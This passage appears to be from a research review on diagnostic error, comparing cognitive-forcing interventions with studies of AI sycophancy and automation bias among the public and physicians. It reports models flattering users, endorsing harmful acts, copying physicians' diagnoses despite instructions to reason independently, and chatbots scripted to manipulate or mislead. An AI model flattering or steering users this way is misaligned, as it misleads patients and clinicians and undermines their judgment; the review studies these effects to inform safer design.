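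Studies of other courses found changes in what people knew but did not show that they made better diagnoses. Internal medicine residents who took a long course on diagnostic error became better at recognising biases, but the researchers did not look at errors with patients. Smith and Slack had teachers help family medicine residents apply the ideas to patients with new diagnoses, but according to Hartigan and colleagues, the residents became no better at recognising when they were at risk of bias in the clinic. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* covers only 13 studies, of which one is a randomised trial. Five of the studies concern cognitive bias, and the others concern prejudice toward groups of patients.

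The main exception is *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Debiasing Improves Assessment and Treatment Selection* (2016), in which Jenkins and Youngstrom tested training in the diagnosis of childhood bipolar disorder. They recruited 137 mental health professionals across the United States, with an average of almost nine years' experience. All of them watched a brief online presentation about the disorder, and 56 also received less than half an hour of training in cognitive pitfalls and how to avoid them. Everyone then diagnosed the same four written cases. The trained group made 1.5 errors on average and the control group 3.0, a difference of 1.67 standard deviations, which is about eight times the average effect in the meta-analysis.

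The training may have helped because it warned clinicians of the exact mistakes they could make in two of the cases. In one, about a depressed 14-year-old girl, the researchers counted it as an error to diagnose depression without also raising the possibility of past mania. That error was made by 23 per cent of the trained clinicians and 69 per cent of the controls. In the other, a seven-year-old boy had signs of both mania and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and 29 per cent of the trained group and 59 per cent of the controls missed at least one of the two conditions.

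In a third case, clinicians estimated the probability that a ten-year-old boy had bipolar disorder. About 6 per cent of children in such a clinic have it, which is odds of 0.064 to 1. Having a second-degree relative with the disorder multiplies the odds by 2.5, and the boy's questionnaire score multiplies them by 2.3, which gives odds of 0.37 to 1, or a probability of 27 per cent. The control group estimated 46 per cent on average, and the group trained in this method estimated 34. Asking "Sure?", as the SLOW trial did, doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to do this calculation. All but one of that trial's participants got the case on base rates wrong, and the one who got it right was in the control group.

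Jenkins and Youngstrom's result, which they present as evidence for debiasing, is at least as good evidence for teaching people about a particular disorder. Their package included symptom checklists, a mnemonic for the signs that distinguish bipolar disorder, and figures for weighing test results, along with general advice to ask what else a problem might be. The trial can't show which of these worked. Nobody tested the clinicians on a different disorder, where only the general advice would have been useful, or tested them again months later. The benefit was also smallest in the most typical case, an 11-year-old girl with classic mania, where 61 per cent of trained clinicians still made an error, compared with 82 per cent of the rest.

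### Bias or missing knowledge

The trials bear on the dispute over whether diagnostic errors come mainly from biased thinking or from gaps in knowledge. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for emergency medicine residents, attributes medical errors largely to failures of cognition. If so, clinicians often have the knowledge they need, and a well-designed interruption should help them use it. Reminders should work without adding any facts and should help experienced doctors as well as novices. If errors come from missing knowledge, reminders and extra time should help little, and lists, teaching and experience should help more.

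Much of the evidence fits the knowledge account. The SLOW reminder and Norman's instruction to slow down both failed, and the list in Berlin worked only when it supplied the answer. Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad also compared their fourth-year trainees with 36 first-year trainees. The senior group made significantly fewer errors (p = 0.002), while neither time nor lists made a significant difference. That the lists didn't help doesn't fit well with the knowledge account, though the small sample could explain it.

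Defenders of the bias account have reasonable replies. O'Sullivan and Schofield wrote cases that required no advanced knowledge, and experienced doctors still fell for the same traps as students. Lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain that, even if SLOW failed to prevent it. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that different biases call for different remedies. A delay or a set of early alternatives may be enough for someone fixed on a first impression, but someone who discounts contrary evidence needs to be made to look for it. On this view, a general checklist fails because it applies the same remedy to every bias.

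That reply would be more useful if researchers could reliably tell which bias a clinician had. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* cites three broad studies of doctors in which the measured frequency ranged from 5.9 to 87.8 per cent for anchoring and from 7.8 to 75.6 per cent for availability bias. Differences that large probably reflect how researchers define and provoke the biases as much as how doctors think, so a hospital couldn't use these figures to decide which bias its remedy should target.

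Residents gained from reflection and students did not, which suggests that each account is right about some clinicians. If so, the average effect of forcing would be small because most trials mix cases where the clinician has the relevant knowledge with cases where they lack it, and in the studies with students that knowledge is often missing.

### From written cases to patients

AHRQ gives several reasons to expect even smaller benefits on the wards. Experiments often use complex cases, where there is more room for improvement, and recruit students and residents, who in some studies gain more from checklists than experts do. They also require participants to use the tool every time, which clinicians may not do in practice. Checklists take time and can lead doctors to order more tests and scans, effects that most of the experiments did not measure. Hartigan and colleagues add that most studies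 are small and from a single centre.

There is even less research on other professions and outcomes. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* cites a review of 77 studies of bias in nursing, only five of which tested a remedy. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes a review of 20 studies of bias among doctors, in which only seven studies gave any information on whether bias led to errors in treatment. Treatment matters most to the patient, and the Edinburgh interviews suggest that forcing might improve a plan without improving the diagnosis. In their 2025 review of two decades of research on diagnostic safety, Khan and colleagues call for studies of clinicians' thinking in real practice and for interventions that help clinicians recognise their own mistakes.

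A few interventions have improved results with real patients. Hartigan and colleagues describe hospital doctors who used a guided reflection tool to review patients who had returned after discharge, and who then changed how they planned discharges. Readmissions within 30 days fell and stayed lower. Emergency physicians who systematically checked cases with one another had fewer adverse events, and additional independent readings of mammograms modestly increased the number of breast cancers found. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* reports that errors in one primary care setting fell by 77 per cent with a standard questionnaire and a continuing education programme between physicians and neurosurgeons.

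None of these studies tested a forced pause by itself. The hospital doctors learned what had happened to their patients, the emergency physicians had a colleague, the mammograms had another reader, and the primary care physicians had specialists and a set of questions to ask. A language model could in principle serve as the colleague or the second reader, but the mammogram result shows that it would have to make its judgment independently of the first, as the additional readers did.

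## Experiments with the public: agreement and forced thinking

Experiments with members of the public show that when an AI agrees with people, they become more confident that they are right and trust the AI more. Other experiments show that steps that force people to think can stop them from following some of an AI's mistakes, though people often do better on those questions without AI. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately, so it is still unclear how well forced thinking works when the AI agrees with the user.

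### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint that *Science* published in 2026, examines how often models side with users who ask for advice about personal conduct, and what happens when they do. In this setting, a model can flatter users even while contradicting them. For example, it might tell a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them, which rejects the user's claim but is still what they hoped to hear.

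The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 11,587 posts, questions and statements. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned 39 per cent of the time, and the models apparently did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The last 2,000 items were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had blamed all of these posters, but the models cleared them 51 per cent of the time.

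These rates are less reliable than they look. The first two leave out responses that took no clear side, which were the majority. The median model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. On the forum posts, the models could reply only with a verdict, so a model choosing at random would have cleared about half the posters. Including posts where the forum had sided with the poster would have helped separate sycophancy from poor judgment.

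The experiments with people don't have this problem, because the researchers decided which side the AI took. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. They then read either a reply in which GPT-4o sided with the poster or a rewritten one that blamed the poster. The second experiment, with 801 people, was similar, but the researchers told half of them that the reply came from another person. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

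| Effect of an agreeing reply, on seven-point scales | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, human or AI source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those the AI had blamed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those it had supported. Participants also rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and said they were more likely to return for similar advice, which gives developers a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

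The experiments compared an AI that approves with one that disapproves. No group received a neutral reply, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from blame making people contrite. No one knew who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right to. The experiments do show that an AI's verdict influences people even when an experimenter has chosen it in advance.

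It's hard to say how much of this applies to diagnosis, where the user's self-image is less at stake and a scan can settle the question. But the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, much as a sycophantic model might leave thrombosis off its list of possible causes for the swollen leg.

### Whether people notice

Some steps users can take against sycophancy require them to suspect it, and the participants in these experiments apparently didn't. They often described the agreeable AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they mentioned objectivity about as often when the AI had taken their side as when it had condemned them. In the experiment that varied the source, agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

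This evidence is indirect. Each participant used only one version of the AI and had nothing to compare it with. A physician who consults the same model every day has more chances to notice that it always agrees, although sycophancy is much harder to notice in a model that agrees only half the time.

General wariness of AI didn't protect people either. Those who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower than those who believed the same reply came from a person, but its agreement influenced both groups about equally. A hospital that only reminds its staff to be sceptical of AI might therefore lower their trust in the model without making them less confident in a diagnosis it has endorsed.

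In most experiments on forcing, the software imposes the step on every case, so users need not suspect anything.

### Forced steps against wrong advice

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants chose which ingredient to remove from a meal and what to replace it with, each from a list of about ten. The AI, which did not flatter anyone, gave correct suggestions for three quarters of the meals. For the rest, it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing one that had few.

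Each participant worked under two conditions. In the ordinary versions, the AI's suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, and one of these versions also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In the forced versions, participants had to click for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make a choice before seeing it, which they could then revise. Another version had no AI. The table combines the two ordinary versions and the three forced ones.

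| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly named | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole swap right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Copied the AI's whole wrong swap | – | 30% | 26% |

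When the AI was wrong, people with a forced step found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the advice immediately. But people without AI found it 49 per cent of the time, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient fell from 64 to 48 per cent. Overreliance on the whole swap fell from 30 to 26 per cent, which could easily be chance.

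Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all the questions, probably because of underreliance. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people who saw its advice at once removed the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time, while people with a forced step did so about 67 per cent of the time. That gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, these forced steps improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than about one question in five. A hospital might use them even if its AI is wrong less often than that, since a missed clot does far more harm than an unnecessary scan.

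The three forced designs did not differ significantly from one another, so private commitment (the choose-first design) did no detectably better than looking at a message for 30 seconds. But with 199 people spread over so many conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Their evidence is mainly correlational. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, which could simply mean that people who accept every suggestion find the system pleasant to use. Participants found the forced versions more complex than the ordinary ones but did not find the task harder. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that was not significant.

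The researchers also compared people with high and low need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got the whole swap right from 2 to 11 per cent among high scorers and from 3 to about 6 per cent among low scorers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites this result as a reason to consider the trait when designing AI support. A larger benefit for people who enjoy thinking is plausible, but the standard errors are large enough that the difference between the two gains could be chance. Forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient to remove, by 21 percentage points among high scorers and 17 among low scorers.

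### Telling people what to think about

None of these designs told participants what to do with the extra time, though later papers sometimes suggest otherwise. For example, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that Buçinca's participants had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but no version of the experiment asked them to.

Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment did direct people's thinking. Their 214 participants used an AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and participants decided whether the draft was ready to use. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, and some answered both kinds. A control group answered no questions.

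The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Combining the two kinds of question did not help further and may have done harm. Yet participants found the "what if" questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions. Similarly, doctors and students liked the SLOW checklist even though they diagnosed no better with it. A hospital that chose its forced step by staff preference could therefore easily pick a less effective one.

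Another approach is to give people only part of the AI's reasoning, so that they have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none. But Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, point out that the partial explanation was less effective than the full one, which gave people everything they needed to check the answer.

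Work by Vasconcelos and colleagues may explain why. They propose that people check an AI's answer when checking seems worth the effort. In their five studies with 731 people, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, a marked route through a network is quick to check because anyone can add up the distances, but if half of the route is missing, people have to solve part of the problem themselves.

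On this account, a sycophantic answer is among the least likely to be checked properly. When the model agrees with a physician's diagnosis of cellulitis, testing that answer means questioning the patient again, which takes as much work as making the diagnosis did. Checking also seems to offer little benefit because the two opinions already agree. A forced step can make the physician spend time checking but can't ensure that they focus on the right question.

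Forcing may also fail completely where the answer is hard to check. Vejandla and colleagues tested three forced steps in a 2026 experiment with 373 people, who used AI recommendations to judge the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that none of the three reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. That fits the suggestion from the meal experiment that forcing does less for people who don't enjoy effortful thought. Participants also had nothing in front of them that could confirm the risk of violence, whereas people can check a photograph for rice.

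An earlier experiment on similar emergencies had more success by changing the AI's advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI offered only a descriptive flag, without recommending an action, the bias did not appear. The two experiments can't be compared directly because they differed in more than the remedy, but changing the AI's advice required no extra effort from anyone.

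### Warnings before and during the task

A warning takes less effort than a forced step, because the user only has to read it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings using a made-up disease. Participants judged whether each patient was ill by whether there were more dark or light cells in a tissue image. An AI advised them on the first 60 images and made the same kind of mistake each time it erred. They then judged 25 more images without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

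In the first experiment, one group read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, and another read that it was right 80 per cent of the time. These statements are equivalent, but the first group was less likely to follow wrong advice or acquire the bias. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also made people less likely to acquire the bias. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. People who used the AI made more errors than this group even when they had read the warning, so the warning only partly offset the effect of the bad advice, as with the remedy in the meal experiment.

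The bias also carried over to the last 25 images, so bad advice can affect decisions made without consulting the AI. This doesn't establish whether a sycophantic model has a similar lasting effect, since it mostly returns the bias that its user brought.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings and forced steps in conversation. They built a browser tool with a cartoon dog that sat beside a chatbot and barked when a second model detected a manipulative message. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation on social media across 28 exchanges. At ten set points, the chatbot used one of five tactics, such as warmly praising one hotel over a similar one nearby that was cheaper and better rated. Participants then made a choice, and the researchers counted how often they followed the chatbot.

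| Group (30 people each) | Went along with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warning at the time, which they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the warning with a required reply would work best, but only the dismissible warning made a significant difference. Half the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got the dismissible warning. The results give designers little reason to require a reply, though they don't show that requiring one is harmful, because the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance.

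The requirement was both burdensome and easy to satisfy. Including false alarms, the dog barked at nearly half of the messages, or about 13 times per person. Each time, participants in the forced group had to type something before they could continue, but any text would do. So many interruptions may have used up the patience people needed for the decisions, though the researchers did not measure attention or effort. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in people's decisions, mentions findings that forcing can worsen automation bias and refers to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

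The dismissable warning may have worked because it was specific. It named the suspected tactic just before the decision that the tactic was meant to influence. Similarly, in the trials of checklists without AI, a list of diseases tended to help more than a reminder to think harder.

Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative, and 80 per cent never flagged a scripted one. They flagged only 4 per cent of the sycophantic messages, which is further evidence that people rarely notice flattery. The dismissable warning changed participants' choices without making them flag more messages, so people can apparently resist a tactic without reporting it.

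### Advice that adapts to the user

Most of these tests of forcing used fixed advice in a single exchange. The simulated AI in the meal experiment made the same suggestion whatever the participant had chosen, and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. When it was wrong, about half of the participants would have found the right ingredient without it. A forced step could therefore help by giving them time to find the answer themselves.

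By contrast, the physician who suspects cellulitis starts with a wrong answer, so a pause would help only if it led to a better one. That seldom happened in the trials without AI when people only reviewed the same facts. The same steps would therefore probably reduce overreliance less than Buçinca and colleagues found when the model is sycophantic and has been given the user's view.

The live-chat experiment on personal conflicts has the opposite limitation. Its AI supported each participant's account of events, but no participant had to complete a step designed to counter the AI's agreement.

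*AI Watchdog* comes closest to testing cognitive forcing against sycophancy, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues say they knew of no earlier test of forcing against manipulation in longer conversations. But the sycophancy in their experiment was a compliment followed by a suggestion, such as praise for the user's taste before a travel tip. The chatbot did not repeat the user's opinion, and its suggestions were not necessarily bad. People accepted 77 per cent of them, but the experiment did not test the same suggestions without the compliments, so it can't show how much the flattery contributed. Every group also used the same flattering chatbot, so the results can't show whether forcing works less well against a sycophantic adviser than against an independent one.

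A direct test would give some people a sycophantic adviser, which follows their view, and others an independent one, with both advisers equally accurate when they aren't told the person's view. Half of each group would complete a forced thinking step. The researchers would record everyone's unaided answers first and look mainly at cases where people started out wrong. The independent adviser would disagree with many of these people, and the forced step might help them take the disagreement seriously. Those with the sycophantic adviser would mostly find that it agreed with them, so any improvement would have to come from their own thinking.

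Such a test would also have to compare private with disclosed commitment, since only a disclosed answer gives a sycophantic model something to repeat.

Another limit is that these experiments were short. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly evaluated forcing as a short-term measure within one session. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average. A physician would face the same forced step with every patient for years. In that time, they could learn when the model tends to flatter, but they could also start entering meaningless answers, such as a single full stop, to get past the step.

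## Trials with clinicians who consult AI

Physicians make worse diagnoses when some of an AI's advice is wrong, and the remedies tested so far protect them only partly. Physicians were no more accurate when they judged a case before seeing the AI's answer than when they saw the answer first. Warning cues helped in one trial, but other models produced the cues. In most of these trials, the researchers fixed the AI's advice in advance, so the physician's opinion could not affect it. In the one trial where it could, the model often repeated what the physician had written.

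### Wrong advice and trained physicians

In a trial in Pakistan, researchers planted an error in the AI's advice about a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that the physicians on the case had never seen. Bihorac (2026) describes this example in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*.

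*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included practice in judging a model's output. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary references. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

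Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Those averages understate the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because they include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered accuracy on the other three by about 29 points. The averages also include physicians who never saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

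The trial had no group without AI, so the flawed advice may have made physicians perform worse than they would have alone, or it may only have failed to give them the help the others got. The trial also can't measure the course's effect, since everyone took it.

An earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), did measure unaided accuracy. In it, 457 clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. On two cases without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. They then saw six cases with an AI's prediction, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had trained to be biased.

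The accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the accurate model raised accuracy by 4.4 points when clinicians saw the map. The map did little to reduce the harm from the biased models, although one of the main reasons to show a map is to reveal when a model relies on the wrong thing.

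Beginners may benefit even less from good advice. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly help them.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. The 225 physicians made harmful choices in 49 per cent of the targeted decisions when the AI was set to mislead them, and in 2 per cent when the same AI was set to help. Clinical experience did not clearly protect them, and most of those who made harmful choices reported nothing unusual about the misleading AI.

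In all these trials, the researchers decided when the AI would be wrong, regardless of what the clinician thought. They measured the risk that a physician who would have correctly diagnosed myasthenia gravis diagnoses ALS instead because of the AI's advice. Sycophancy creates a different risk, that a physician who already wrongly suspects ALS keeps that diagnosis because the AI doesn't object.

Findings about the first physician are useful but indirect evidence about the second. If clinicians accept advice that conflicts with the blood test in front of them, they will probably also accept advice that matches what they already believe. But the size of the effect does not carry over, because a physician who is already wrong has no correct diagnosis to abandon, and bad advice can only keep them from reaching one.

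### How much scrutiny AI deserves

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu respond to such findings by arguing that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. They also argue that how closely physicians should scrutinise an AI depends on how much better or worse it performs than the physicians do.

The first half of that reply is hard to dispute on the evidence from Pakistan. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice from ChatGPT with sound advice from ChatGPT, so the trial gives no evidence that the same errors from a consultant neurologist would have done less damage, and they might well have done more. "Automation bias" may therefore be too specific a name for the effect, which could be ordinary trust in a source that is usually good.

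The second half matters more for choosing a remedy. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group's cases contained serious errors, and physicians who knew that would be right to distrust all of them. If an error lowers accuracy by 29 points on the case where it occurs, an AI that makes such errors in one case in ten lowers its users' average accuracy by about three points compared with a perfect adviser. That loss could easily be smaller than the benefit of its good advice. Based on Jabbour's figures for predictions without heat maps, the AI helps overall as long as fewer than about a fifth of its predictions are biased. If scrutiny made clinicians reject good advice as readily as bad, they would lose that benefit.

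Sycophancy makes it harder to judge whether a model performs better than its users, because its performance depends on what they tell it. A hospital might find that a model outperforms its physicians when given only the case. It could reasonably conclude that physicians should usually defer to the model, but the result overstates the model's value as a check if the model often repeats what physicians tell it. The hospital would also need to test the model on cases that include a physician's mistaken opinion.

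Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's rule also does not specify which AI answers clinicians should scrutinize. If the AI is sycophantic, some of that scrutiny has to go to answers that agree with the clinician.

### Who answers first

Physicians and models can influence each other's opinions, so the order in which they answer might matter. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Their 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions on how to collaborate.

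In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and could read the model's five diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before giving their own answers. The clinician-first group used disclosed commitment. Its 43 physicians first answered using ordinary references but no AI. They then pasted in the case together with their answers, read the model's analysis, and either revised their answers or kept them.

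| | AI-first | Clinician-first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 10 min 31 s | 11 min 28 s |
| Physicians who typed nothing beyond the required input | 11% | 33% |
| Sampled AI answers that contained all three of a clinician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Sampled AI answers that contained all of a clinician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

Both groups did better than physicians without AI, who averaged 75 per cent. That baseline is the clinician-first group's average before they saw the model's answers. Some of that group's improvement could come from taking a second look, but second looks hardly helped in the trials without AI, so most of it is probably due to the model.

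The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten. AI-first could therefore be moderately better. Making the clinician answer first is unlikely to improve scores by more than about two points, at least with this model and these cases. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient. That difference was significant but a secondary result.

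This does not make AI-first safer. The model alone scored 87 per cent, well above the unaided physicians, so anything that led physicians to follow it more closely would have raised their scores. Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians find the model's answer more persuasive when they see it before forming their own. If so, AI-first physicians would also follow more of its mistakes, but this would barely affect their scores on cases the model handles well.

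The last two rows of the table are the most direct evidence of sycophancy in any of these trials. The team member who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that the model seemed to be using the physicians' answers, although it had been instructed to complete its own analysis before considering them. The researchers then sampled 29 exchanges from each group, all from the same two cases, and had GPT-4o judge which of the clinicians' items appeared in the model's analysis. AI-first physicians had never written an unaided list, so the researchers compared the model's answers in that group with lists from the clinician-first group. This gives a fair idea of how often a model would match a physician's list by coincidence.

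It rarely did. If the model either repeated the physician's diagnoses or answered as it would alone, it would have repeated them in about 46 per cent of cases, close to the half-deferential model in the swollen-leg example. With so few exchanges, the true rate could easily be a third or 60 per cent. Lopez and colleagues later found the same kind of steering in much larger simulations, though it was much weaker in some newer models than in those of GPT-4's generation.

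The trial's software could make this steering look like independent support. It combined the two analyses in a table that credited each diagnosis to the clinician, the AI or both, so a diagnosis the model had copied from the physician would appear as one both had reached. In the survey afterwards, 97 per cent of the clinician-first group agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. That increase may have been reasonable for many of them, but the trial did not measure whether their confidence matched their accuracy.

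Yet the clinician-first group improved by seven points, which could not have happened if the AI had only repeated the physicians' ideas. The group probably improved because the AI gave five diagnoses and the physicians had given three, so even a list that included all three of a physician's diagnoses had room for two more. After the physicians read the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The simple probability model assumes that a deferential answer contains nothing new, so it overstates the loss from sycophancy when the answer is a long list.

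The exploratory analysis did not separate physicians whose lists were right from those whose lists were wrong, so it can't show how many mistakes the model would have caught if it hadn't seen the lists. Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as a source of hypotheses, not confirmation of them.

They also attribute AI's benefit to their collaborative design. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, found no significant improvement when physicians used the ordinary chatbot. But about a third of the physicians in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the later one, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

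Neither order produced two independent opinions. In AI-first work, the physician sees the model's answer before forming an opinion, while in clinician-first work, as Everett and colleagues set it up, the model receives the physician's opinion before producing an answer. Private commitment, in which physicians record their own answer first but don't share it with the model, would have kept both opinions independent. A few participants apparently did this by mistake. Six people in the clinician-first group departed from the instructions in at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. That is far too few to analyse, but it shows that the change in procedure would be small.

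Published advice does not always distinguish the two kinds of commitment. Bihorac cites a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in which W. Michael Brode recommends that physicians form an assessment before consulting AI, and asks developers to build software that lets them do so. A physician could follow this advice and then paste the assessment into the prompt. Bihorac more precisely suggests that hospitals ask for a demonstration before buying a diagnostic tool. The physician and the AI would each record an impression before either sees the other's, and the hospital would watch what happens when they disagree.

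### Judging first as the AI gets worse

Participants in an experiment on heart sounds did withhold their judgments from the AI. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but set its answers by hand so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

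Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened and gave a verdict and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's verdict, and could then change their own. The AI's answers were fixed, so the second group's first verdict was a private commitment.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten to 58 per cent in the last. Judging first made no significant difference overall (p = 0.72). In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for the others, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. The change in accuracy across the blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037). But each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the gap in the last block could be due to chance and is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

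In the group that judged first, participants' unaided verdicts stayed about equally accurate throughout. In the last three blocks, accuracy with the AI was lower, so people were giving up correct answers. Their confidence in their own first verdicts had dropped significantly by the third block, although those verdicts were no worse, while their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed. Committing to an answer first lets people compare it with the AI's, but doesn't give them a reason to prefer it.

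Hardly any participants worked out that the AI was now always wrong, even though in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction. Afterwards, only six participants mentioned declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who had recognised the pattern could have scored 100 per cent by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer.

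Participants also lost accuracy by distrusting a good AI. In the first block, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time and the people using it only 81 per cent. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that the right amount of scrutiny depends on who is better at the task. To do well throughout this experiment, participants would have had to defer to the AI more at the start and much less by the end, without being told when to switch.

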